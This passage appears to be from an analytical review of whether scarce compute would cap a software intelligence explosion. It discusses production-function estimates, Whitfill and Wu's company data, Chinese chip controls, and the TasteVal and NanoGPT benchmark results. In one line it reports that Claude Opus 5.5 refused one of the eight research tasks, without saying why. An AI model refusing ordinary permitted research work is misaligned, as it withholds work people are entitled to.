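Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* made the sceptical argument in 2025. Lacking a good estimate of how easily thought can replace experiments in AI research, it used one from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. It concluded that at such a value an explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold, which fits the calculation for ρ = −0.4.

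Epoch AI also noted that, among fields of software, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each around 3 to 4 times a year. The similar rates suggested that experiments mattered for progress. They match less closely now that some estimates put software progress near 10 times a year, and even identical rates could not show that compute was irreplaceable.

Davidson replied in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), a self-described rough research note. Economists estimate ρ at about −1.2 to −0.15 for the wider economy, but Davidson gave several reasons to expect a value closer to zero in AI research.

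More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same hardware. Davidson thinks the real input to research is the number of experiments, not the amount of compute.

Researchers may also be able to predict how a method will behave in a large run from smaller experiments. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent shortcut, so manufacturing data could easily overstate the bottleneck.

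Better researchers would choose better experiments. Economic estimates cover the effect of having more workers, but not of having cleverer or faster-thinking ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times faster. If that is right, a ceiling of 5.7 (ρ = −0.4) is too low, because researchers no better than today's best would already exceed it. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and researchers may overrate the value of talent.

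Davidson makes a similar argument from the maximum speed-up that abundant labour could produce. After talking to AI researchers, Davidson found a ceiling below 10× implausible and one below 30× fairly implausible, which would put ρ between −0.2 and 0. This mostly restates an intuition as a value of ρ. As Davidson acknowledges, a sceptic who thinks that experiments limit research would accept the low ceiling.

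The bottleneck may also weaken if researchers have time to reorganise their work. Estimates of ρ tend to be higher over long periods, perhaps because companies gradually invent production methods that suit the inputs they have. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks. But they would have to find out which new methods worked, and that could itself require experiments.

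Davidson's highest-ranked objection is that AI could improve by several routes. AI researchers might write better software around existing models or have models generate their own training data. The production function treats research as limited by its weakest link, but if any one route needs little experiment compute, researchers can take that route instead. This is a good objection to using a single ρ for all research, although a route has to allow a lot of progress to support an explosion, and nobody knows which routes do.

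Davidson concluded from a ρ range of −0.2 to 0 that compute would probably not slow an explosion much in its early stages. The table only partly supports this. With 1,000 times the labour, progress is 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 but only 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2. That threefold difference is small compared with the later gap, but it would matter to anyone trying to keep up with events. Acceleration in the feedback loop can also end long before the pace nears its ceiling.

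Davidson gave a "very tentative" 10–40% chance that a software intelligence explosion "happens despite compute bottlenecks". An explosion here means that effective training compute grows by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year without more hardware. Davidson later explained on LessWrong that this could happen at any point, but that he had the period around full automation of AI research in mind when he gave the estimate. Progress could accelerate on fixed hardware and still fall far short of this definition.

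The speed-up required depends heavily on the current rate of software progress. If software improves threefold each year, five orders of magnitude take about ten and a half years, so fitting them into one year would require an average speed-up of more than ten times. If it improves tenfold each year, they take five years, and a fivefold speed-up would be enough. A ceiling of 4 on the speed-up rules out both cases, a ceiling of 5.7 barely allows the second, and a ceiling of 32 allows both. The newer estimates of software progress therefore make Davidson's scenario easier to reach, as long as the higher rate does not itself depend on growing compute.

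### Whether useful tests have to be large

The strength of Davidson's point about cheaper experiments depends on what a useful experiment is. Sceptics can reply that the most informative tests are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that better algorithms do not make these any more numerous. Whitfill and Wu express this with a second version of their model, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments:

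E = x · (research compute / training compute)

Research compute is the compute the company uses for experiments, and training compute is the compute it uses for frontier training. The factor x describes how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests. It is 1 if they need full-scale tests, and 1,000 if a test at a thousandth of the frontier scale is just as informative.

A company with 10²⁷ FLOP for experiments and a frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP can run 1,000 tests at 1% of the frontier scale. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, a test at that scale produces a more capable model but still takes 10²⁴ FLOP, so the company can still run only 1,000. Davidson would say that it can now run 2,000 tests, each using half the compute to train a model as capable as before. A sceptic would say that those tests no longer reveal much about the models the company wants to build.

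Frontier-scale tests have also required steadily more compute over time. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a company needs five times as much experiment compute each year to run the same number of tests at 1% of their size. If the amount of hardware were fixed, the compute needed per test would stop rising, but the number of such tests couldn't grow either.

Large tests probably matter because some ideas seem to work only on large models. Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI gives the examples of reasoning training and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Both would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, but they became important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Researchers could think of the ideas earlier, but they needed larger models to find out whether the ideas worked.

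Large tests also require less skill to interpret. According to Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms, an innovation whose gain grows with compute is easier to see in a bigger experiment. Even a badly built Transformer trained at 2026 scale would obviously beat an LSTM, perhaps by 100 times instead of the 1,000 times a well-built one would achieve. In a small test, the same innovation would have only a narrow advantage over a carefully tuned older method, and researchers could easily miss it.

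The history of the field doesn't clearly show whether major advances depend on large experiments. Josephson argued that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A commenter replied that researchers first developed the three largest advances identified in Josephson's essay at tiny scale, though the versions in modern systems probably owe something to bigger experiments. Both can be right, since an idea may look promising in a small model and still need large tests before a company risks an expensive training run on it.

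Davidson notes that progress had not slowed as near-frontier experiments became rarer worldwide, but this point is weaker for individual companies. A reader of Davidson's post observed that a company that raises its spending per model from $1 million to $100 million can raise its experiment budget by the same factor, and so run as many near-frontier tests as before. Davidson replied, without much confidence, that training runs had grown faster than companies' total compute. Denain and Wu's low figure for final training runs suggests that OpenAI still had plenty of room for experiments in 2024. If leading companies could still run as many large tests as before, we would expect steady progress, so that progress is weak evidence of what would happen if they could run too few.

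The most important unknown is whether x, the ratio of frontier scale to test scale, would rise. Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant x, however large, does not change the conditions for an explosion. But if AI researchers learned to predict frontier results from ever smaller tests, the effective number of experiments would grow on fixed hardware. Going from tests at a hundredth of frontier scale to tests at a ten-thousandth would multiply that number by 100. This takes skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, which researchers have begun to measure in AI systems.

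### One slow researcher with today's chips

Another commenter on Davidson's post argued that the production function leads to absurd conclusions. The commenter imagined a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as capable as a typical AI company employee but thinks ten times more slowly. Someone in that world could take a ρ of about −0.4 and conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about four times as fast as Bob, even though real AI companies are obviously much faster than that.

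An example shows where the absurdity comes from. A company has 1,000 typical researchers, and L and K are both set to 1 for that company, with a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4. Bob supplies one ten-thousandth of the company's labour. The formula then makes the company about 1,900 times as fast as Bob, and a company with unlimited labour more than 10,000 times as fast as Bob, neither of which is absurd.

The low ceiling appears only if we set L = K = 1 in Bob's world and keep a at 0.5. Those settings treat labour and compute as equally valuable there, although Bob could not use the chips already available. The formula fitted to the real company puts labour's weight in Bob's world at about 0.98. The same answer applies to the commenter's opposite example, in which AI companies have all their staff but only a person with an abacus for compute.

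A ceiling therefore has no meaning without a justified starting point, though the objection does not refute the formula. Davidson defended equal weights by noting that companies pay very high salaries to top researchers, who keep asking for more compute, so neither input is close to worthless. This supports an intermediate value of a, but not 0.5 in particular.

The choice of starting weight, a, has a large effect on the ceiling. If a is one third, in line with Ho and Whitfill's spending figures, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6 for ρ = −0.2 and from 4 to 2.25 for ρ = −0.5. A ceiling of 7.6 would rule out Davidson's five orders of magnitude in a year if software now improves threefold a year, but not if it improves tenfold. The starting weight deserves as much attention as ρ, though ρ has received most of it so far.

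The commenter's argument from the field's real history is harder to answer. Since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, experiment compute had grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by only three or four. If the two inputs are balanced today and ρ is −0.4, compute would have been so scarce in 2012 that 10% more researchers would have sped up progress by only about 0.1%. That is hard to believe, and Davidson agreed that it was a reason to put ρ above −0.2 in this version of the formula.

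The argument is much weaker if the research input is the number of near-frontier experiments rather than raw compute. Davidson guessed that this number had stayed level or fallen slightly over the decade, while effective labour had grown perhaps tenfold. Even a ρ of −0.4 is compatible with changes that small. Sceptics therefore have a stronger case if they argue that the bottleneck is near-frontier experiments rather than raw compute.

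Against that version, the commenter imagined a company with OpenAI's resources whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. If this company would progress about ten times more slowly than OpenAI, then one whose staff all matched OpenAI's best researchers and thought ten times faster might progress ten times faster. It would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of better researchers ran out at exactly the present human level.

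Davidson considered this probably the best argument against the frontier version, though not a decisive one. The formula does not depend on such an exact coincidence, because its returns decline gradually, with no abrupt change at the human level. With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, a tenth of the labour makes progress about four times slower, and ten times the labour makes it about 2.4 times faster. But the formula does assume that today's companies are near the point where labour and experiments matter about equally, which would be partly luck.

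Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the right formula, since it depends on how much extra intelligence helps research and on how AI systems differ from people. They prefer to measure how much research output rises when AI capabilities improve slightly, and track how that response changes over time. A single measurement at the starting point could not identify the ceiling, because 1% more labour has the same effect there in every row of the table, whether the ceiling is 4 or does not exist.

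## What company data say about replacing compute with labour

When one input becomes cheaper relative to another, a company trying to keep its costs down uses more of the cheaper one. Economists use the size of that shift to infer how easily one input can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu applied this method to staff and research compute at four AI companies, and they describe the result as a first empirical estimate for frontier AI research.

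### Building the data

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. For each company and year, Whitfill and Wu needed the number of staff, the average wage, the amount of research compute and the price of compute.

Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other employees. To get wages, they divided total staff spending by headcount, using financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. They filled the gaps with the pay of a mid-level research scientist, taken from job advertisements, salary websites, visa records and news reports. For the price of compute, they converted rental rates for the chips each company was probably using into a price per FLOP.

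Research compute was the hardest to estimate. Whitfill and Wu added up Epoch AI's training compute estimates for the models each company released in a year, and reused the previous year's figure if there was no major release. They then divided by three for every company and year, because the press had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

### From prices to an elasticity

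If a company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants done, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution implies

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

K is research compute, L is the number of staff, w is the wage, p is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, the company uses about 1.4 times as much compute per employee, so compute takes up a smaller share of its budget. If σ is 2, it uses four times as much compute per employee, and its spending on compute doubles relative to wages.

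AI companies behaved more like the second case. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose by more than enough to offset the lower price. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 that rises to 0.66 after allowing for their uncertainty about the data. That estimate corresponds to a ρ of 0.61, so scarce compute would put no ceiling on research. With labour and compute equally important at the start, 1,000 times the labour would make progress about 330 times as fast on the same chips. The feedback loop would then accelerate if and only if r was above 1.

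### The opposite answer

Whitfill and Wu's second version uses near-frontier experiments as the input, so the price of one experiment depends on the price of compute and the size of a frontier training run. Training runs grew much faster than chips got cheaper, so the price of an experiment rose faster than wages.

That reverses the interpretation of the same spending. If companies spend a growing share of their budget on something that is getting cheaper, they are probably using it to replace other things. If its price is rising instead, the growing share probably means they cannot do without it.

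In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers and experiments are like drivers and lorries, where an extra driver without a lorry delivers nothing. A million automated researchers would then achieve no more than the existing staff unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grew, and even a high r would not make the loop accelerate.

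This second estimate is seriously flawed because the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, where research compute is always a third of training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason. The equation also includes training compute as an explanatory variable, so the same series appears on both sides and cancels out. The estimate of σ therefore depends only on how headcount moved with relative wages at a given level of training compute, and not on how many experiments companies ran.

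The flaw also weakens an argument for preferring the second version. Whitfill and Wu argue that adding training compute to the equation should not change its estimate of σ if the baseline is correct. But because training compute is also part of the outcome, adding it would probably change the estimate even then.

The elasticity of substitution can also be estimated roughly from growth rates. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, according to figures that Whitfill and colleagues cite. Assuming the number of experiments stayed constant, the company would have had no reason to hire if researchers and experiments were perfect complements. If the cost of each experiment also tripled every year relative to wages, the elasticity would be ln 1.6 / ln 3, or about 0.43. The tripling is a guess based on fourfold growth in training runs and cheaper chips. For the elasticity to be 1, the number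 of near-frontier experiments would need to have fallen by almost half every year, but Davidson guessed that it had stayed level or fallen slightly. So if near-frontier experiments are the right input, labour and experiments look like complements, though probably not perfect ones.

### How well the estimates hold up

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods. The table gives their estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets.

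| Sample or method | Research compute as the input | Near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Using local wages to correct for demand | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

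The baseline estimate is less stable than they suggest by describing the results as qualitatively similar in every case. Calculating compute prices differently reduces it to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1, although the difference from 1 could be chance. At 0.89, abundant labour could make progress at most about 300 times as fast if labour and compute start with equal weight, and about 30 times as fast if labour's weight is one third. The estimate for 2020 onwards is too imprecise to show whether the value is above or below 1.

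The last row shows estimates that allow for the effect of demand on prices. When AI companies compete for researchers, they push up the wages that the equation treats as given. Whitfill and Wu instead predicted the relative price of labour from the general level of skilled wages in each company's location, which a single AI company hardly affects. The estimates changed little, but in the second version local wages fell slightly short of the usual statistical standard for a strong predictor.

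The correction also leaves out other reasons for buying compute. Over these years, researchers showed that larger models worked better, investors supplied far more money and ChatGPT brought in paying customers. These changes would have led companies to buy more chips even if prices had stayed the same. Because compute also got cheaper over the same period, the regression can attribute the whole increase in purchases to the falling price.

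Better algorithms also bias the estimate of σ. If they reduce the compute each experiment needs, the price of a given experiment has fallen faster than the price of chips. Accounting for this in the baseline equation moves σ towards 1 but never past it. For example, if algorithmic efficiency rose as fast as compute prices fell relative to wages, the estimate of 2.58 would become about 1.8.

Assuming a fixed ratio of research to training compute is a problem only if the true ratio changed over time, because the constant in the equation absorbs an error that is the same factor every year. Denain and Wu's later figures suggest that the ratio varies a lot between companies, from a little over three at MiniMax to about nine at OpenAI. Some of the gap between nine and one third comes from definitions, since Epoch AI notes that outsiders do not know how OpenAI distinguishes research compute from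 training compute.

The sample is also very small. Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations, two more than their stated date ranges allow. The data cover only four companies, and standard errors based on so few tend to be too small. All the variation in labour comes from human staff, whom the model treats as interchangeable, so the data cannot show what faster or more capable researchers would do with the same chips.

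The baseline uses better data, while the second version allows for the possibility that useful tests may get bigger as models do. Neither estimate of σ is reliable enough to use in a forecast, but they show that measuring near-frontier experiments instead of compute can change the answer from no bottleneck to an almost complete one.

### A forecast that assumes compute is the limit

Whitfill's study with Snodin and Becker, which forecasts METR's time horizons, takes the compute-limited view to its extreme. In their model, a time horizon depends on effective compute, and software progress follows Jones's equation with experiment compute as the only research input, so researchers' labour has no effect.

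After a while, software efficiency in this model grows at r times the rate of experiment compute. That gives

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experiment compute)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%, which they put at about 0.45. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the horizon grows in proportion to that rate. Halving the growth of compute would therefore halve the growth of time horizons.

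The same assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion. If hardware stopped growing, ideas would keep getting harder to find and software progress would slow towards zero, no matter how many AI researchers the company ran. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say the model is valid only if compute is the bottleneck or, if it isn't, only until an explosion begins.

They applied it to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which imply slower growth from about 2028. A model that can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one with 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than the current trend suggests. The forecast can't be tested yet because the slowdown had not begun by 2026, when OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute, roughly triple its 2025 budget by Epoch AI's estimate.

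The study's evidence comes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for the larger Llama models having too little training text for their size. They inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama ones less carefully than METR usually does. The lines also flattened somewhat for the largest models, and allowing for that would lengthen the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

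This supports the part of the model about training compute, but not the disputed part. Comparing finished AI models of different sizes cannot show whether researchers could have found better algorithms with fewer experiments.

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, using the Cobb-Douglas formula. Halving compute growth then reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because they assume that staff keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. Automation could increase research labour a thousandfold, which would greatly speed up software progress under the same formula. The study is therefore a reasonable guide to the effect of slower compute growth while people still do most of the research, but it offers little evidence about the effect once AI does most of it.

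### Chinese companies short of chips

American export controls have limited Chinese companies' access to advanced chips for years. If skilled researchers could easily replace compute, these companies should be able to keep up with far fewer chips, and losing some of the chips they have should not slow them much.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 made the shortage worse by requiring licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases but expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

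How strongly this suggests that compute is hard to replace depends on how much of its compute Moonshot would lose. If labour and compute are perfect complements, losing half of its compute would double the gap. With equal weights for the two inputs, the gap would double after a loss of about 71% at an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, 75% at an elasticity of 1, and 85% at Whitfill and Wu's baseline of 2.58. Distinguishing an elasticity of 0.7 from one of 1 would therefore require knowing the share lost to within a few percentage points.

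The gap between releases also depends on training time and customer demand for chips. A model with trillions of parameters takes longer to train on fewer chips, even if the researchers already know how to build it. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported that the company stopped taking new subscriptions in July because demand had exceeded its compute. Huxiu's October article *KIMI之殇* (2026) describes research and customer use competing for the company's chips.

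Despite the shortage, Moonshot's models are good. Huxiu reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Liu (2026), in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*, reported that the previous version had revived doubts about whether American companies needed to spend so much on compute, although analysts still expected demand for compute to rise. Similarly, in November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times that size.

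These successes do not show that Chinese researchers replaced compute with their own work, because they also had help from American models. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The documents describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on the output of American ones, partly to offset the chip controls. American companies had already used the compute needed to produce that output, and a company at the frontier would not have such help.

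Distillation has become harder at the same time as the chip rules have tightened. Z.ai planned to release a larger model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, partly because American companies had got better at preventing distillation, according to one of The Business Times' sources. The new chip rule could delay the release into 2027. If Chinese progress slows next year, it will be hard to tell which of the two changes caused the slowdown.

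A better comparison would be between several Chinese companies that relied on overseas chips to different degrees before 19 November. They all face the same obstacles to distillation, so differences in how much they slow down would be better evidence of compute's effect. MiniMax and Z.ai would be useful to include because both rent most of their research compute and, as listed companies, publish accounts. Those accounts could show whether either company hires more researchers when compute becomes harder to get.

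### What companies spend on staff and on research compute

Epoch AI has compiled spending figures for three companies. The Anthropic figures come from press reports and combine staff costs with other costs, so they give only an upper limit on staff spending.

| Company and period | Research and development compute | Staff | Staff as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | at most $2.9 billion | at most 41% |
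| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 25% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 28% |

The applied deep learning research team at the chipmaker Nvidia also spends far more on compute than on employees, according to its leader, Bryan Catanzaro, as quoted by R&D World.

If companies buy the cheapest combination of labour and compute, labour's share of this spending equals its weight a in the production function. In the Cobb-Douglas case, for progress to accelerate on fixed hardware, r would have to be about 4 at MiniMax's labour share, 3.5 at Z.ai's and at least 2.4 at Anthropic's. All three values are above the 2.0 implied by the faster rate of software progress when research input includes both staff and compute.

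The shares are only rough estimates of a. They overstate labour's importance by counting staff who do no research, and understate it by including final training runs in compute. Removing those runs would raise labour's share to about 30% at both Chinese companies. Labour's true weight could be higher still if companies can't hire as many top researchers as they want at current pay, because spending would then understate the value of hiring another. A chip shortage would have the opposite effect.

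A single year's split is also not enough to estimate the elasticity, which depends on how the split changes when prices change. Public accounts are still not detailed enough to show this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports, from the company's filing for its stock market listing, that these expenses rose to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 from $2.334 billion a year earlier. But that total includes the cost of serving customers, which grew rapidly as revenue rose about 14-fold. If companies regularly published figures for research compute and research staff, outsiders could repeat Whitfill and Wu's analysis without guessing the most important input.

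### What a randomised trial would settle

Whitfill and Wu plan to estimate the elasticity with randomised trials. A company could randomly assign different compute budgets to similar research teams and measure the efficiency gains each team finds. Differences between the teams could not then come from chip prices, investors' enthusiasm or managers giving more compute to the most promising projects.

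The effect should be large enough to measure. If compute and labour had equal weights, a team with a tenth of the usual compute would progress at 46% of the normal pace with an elasticity of 2.58, 32% with an elasticity of 1, 24% with 0.7 and 10% with zero. Labour's weight is also uncertain, so the company would need to test at least three compute budgets to estimate both the weight and the elasticity.

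A company can also imitate a software intelligence explosion by taking chips away from a few teams for several months. It couldn't hire a thousand times as many researchers, but it can reproduce the ratio of labour to compute that they would create. In the production function, output depends on this ratio and on the overall scale, and a team with a thousandth of its usual compute works at the same ratio as a company with a thousand times its present labour.

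A second lottery could test whether raw compute or near-frontier experiments matter. Two groups would receive the same total compute, but one could run only small experiments while the other could run a few large ones. The company would then test both groups' best ideas in a much larger run. If the ideas from small experiments worked equally well, there would be little reason to count near-frontier experiments separately, which would support the more optimistic version of the model. If they mostly failed, better algorithms would not relieve the bottleneck just by reducing the compute that small tests need.

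Such a trial could make compute look easier to replace than it is, because a team with little compute could use ideas from other teams' experiments. It could also make compute look harder to replace, because a few months may be too short for researchers to learn to work with less. The trial would not measure how quickly ideas get harder to find, so r would remain uncertain. And if all the researchers were human, it would not show whether AI systems choose and interpret experiments well enough to need less compute than people do.

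## Tests of how well AI systems use experiment compute

The company data covered only human researchers, so they can't show whether AI systems would need less compute for the same discoveries. In the production function, halving the compute an AI researcher needs to learn the same amount has the same effect as doubling K. With equal weights and ρ at −0.4, that would raise the ceiling on the pace of progress from 5.7 to 11.3. A single gain raises the ceiling without removing it, but the ceiling would keep rising on the same chips if AI systems kept getting better at using experiments.

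### Eight research tasks on one chip

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this ability in *TasteVal*. They call it experimental research taste, meaning the ability to design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Their eight tasks include selecting pre-training data, training and fine-tuning language models, and modelling human preferences. They keep the tasks secret so that solutions can't leak into training data, but they published a similar one. In it, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must select the 500 million that will train the best small language model.

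The system under test describes each experiment in words and never writes the code. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiment and reports the results without interpreting them, so good programming can't be mistaken for good judgement. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computation on one Nvidia H100 chip, not counting the system's thinking, and up to 120 hours of elapsed time. The system sees scores on one set of data, but the final result is based on a hidden set.

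For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about their subject, then directed the same coding agent with the same budget. They could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best expert attempt on each task became the baseline.

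A model's compute multiplier is the compute the baseline needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needed. If the best expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each of the oldest and newest models with another AI model closer to it in ability, then converted the results. The table shows 8 of the 20 models they tested.

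| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

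Opus 5.5 did better than the best of about three experts per task, a harder standard than a typical expert. Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' attempts cost $9,123. It refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone hardly changes the result. The intervals are wide because multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks.

Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5 months). If that pace continued and applied to frontier research, AI systems would use the same chips 16 times as efficiently after a year.

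### Reaching the same score sooner

Final scores grew more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months over the whole period with no clear acceleration. Both trends can hold because scores tend to rise quickly at first and then level off, so a slightly better researcher can pass the expert's final score many hours earlier and still finish only a little ahead. The compute multiplier measures compute savings, which are the relevant quantity if compute is the bottleneck. But an explosion would need results well beyond those that experts reach in 40 hours, and the slower growth in final scores is a reason not to assume that the savings would be as large at that level.

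Some of the gain came from replacing experiments with reasoning. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then required it to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment. It began to predict results and set conditions for stopping bad runs. This made it 1.38 times as efficient with compute for 53% more money, although the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no improvement. In this test, research labour substituted for compute, but over a far smaller range than a software intelligence explosion would involve.

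A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 past experiments from the experiments' descriptions and earlier results. The best models had closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030, so this skill is improving much more slowly than the compute multiplier.

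Clear scoring also helps AI systems. On versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts never tried these harder versions, and their performance might have fallen as much, so the result doesn't show that people handle vague goals better than AI systems do.

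Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature in the 540 AI submissions they classified, or in the experts' submissions, 72% of which combined existing methods. The tasks rewarded skilful combination, so they provide little evidence about whether AI systems or experts would be more likely to invent something as important as the Transformer.

Jaffe and Sherburn also added their trend to the growth model of Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, software progress sustains its own acceleration if each point on Epoch AI's index of general capability raises the natural log of research effort by more than 0.154. Cunningham and colleagues estimated an increase of about 0.09, which didn't count better choice of experiments. Counting it makes progress self-sustaining over most of the model's plausible range, if AI does all the research and improves as fast at the frontier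 as on TasteVal. If a third of research spending still goes to people and experiments take more than about 30%, progress is not self-sustaining anywhere in that range.

### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model quickly, provides two years of human work for comparison. In April 2026, METR classified the contest's first 77 records by the depth and source of each idea. Shallow ideas were changes such as adjusting a setting or adopting a library, while moderate ones took expertise to adapt. Deep ideas were novel, and breakthroughs were novel ideas that also spread widely. One breakthrough was the Muon optimiser, a method for updating a model's parameters that was later used to train Kimi K2.

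Training became 31 times faster in total, and shallow and moderate ideas together accounted for a factor of about 21. Grouped by source instead, imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and ideas invented in the contest 1.6. Contestants first caught up with published research, and inventions made up a third of the records after the first 20.

Four records are each credited jointly to a person and an AI agent. The agents, Hiverge, Locus, Aster and Station, are all specialised systems built for research or optimisation. Station found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. None of the four ideas was deep, but they were similar to those behind typical human records from the same period. METR did not know how much compute the agents had used, how much people had guided them or how many attempts had failed,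 so these records provide almost no evidence about efficiency.

METR addressed cost in July with a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person achieves more on larger ones.

To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two leading contestants, who had spent about 142 hours on six records that together made a 9.8% improvement. METR combined this with a language model's estimates for all the records and arrived at about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. This estimate stayed surprisingly stable as the training time fell from three minutes to 90 seconds. In Jones's equation, that would mean β was near zero and ideas were hardly getting harder to find, but METR doubts that the stability would hold over a wider range.

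METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on record 78, which dates from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were zero. GPT-5.5 made training roughly 1% faster and had a horizon of about $2,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster and had a horizon of about $3,300. GPT-5.2 also made a small improvement. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50–60% of the gains from the two best models, because some changes worked only for the exact target score.

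The dollar values depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If people could achieve 1% for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if each 1% cost them $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400.

These agents were wasteful with compute. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. By contrast, the two contestants had set 25 records between them, and each had spent only $3,000–4,000 on chips for all of their own. One contestant told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". Part of the difference comes from the set-up, since METR gave each agent constant access to 32 chips, which left little reason to economise. In TasteVal, where compute was scarce, Opus 4.8 came close to the expert baseline.

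### Results from newer models

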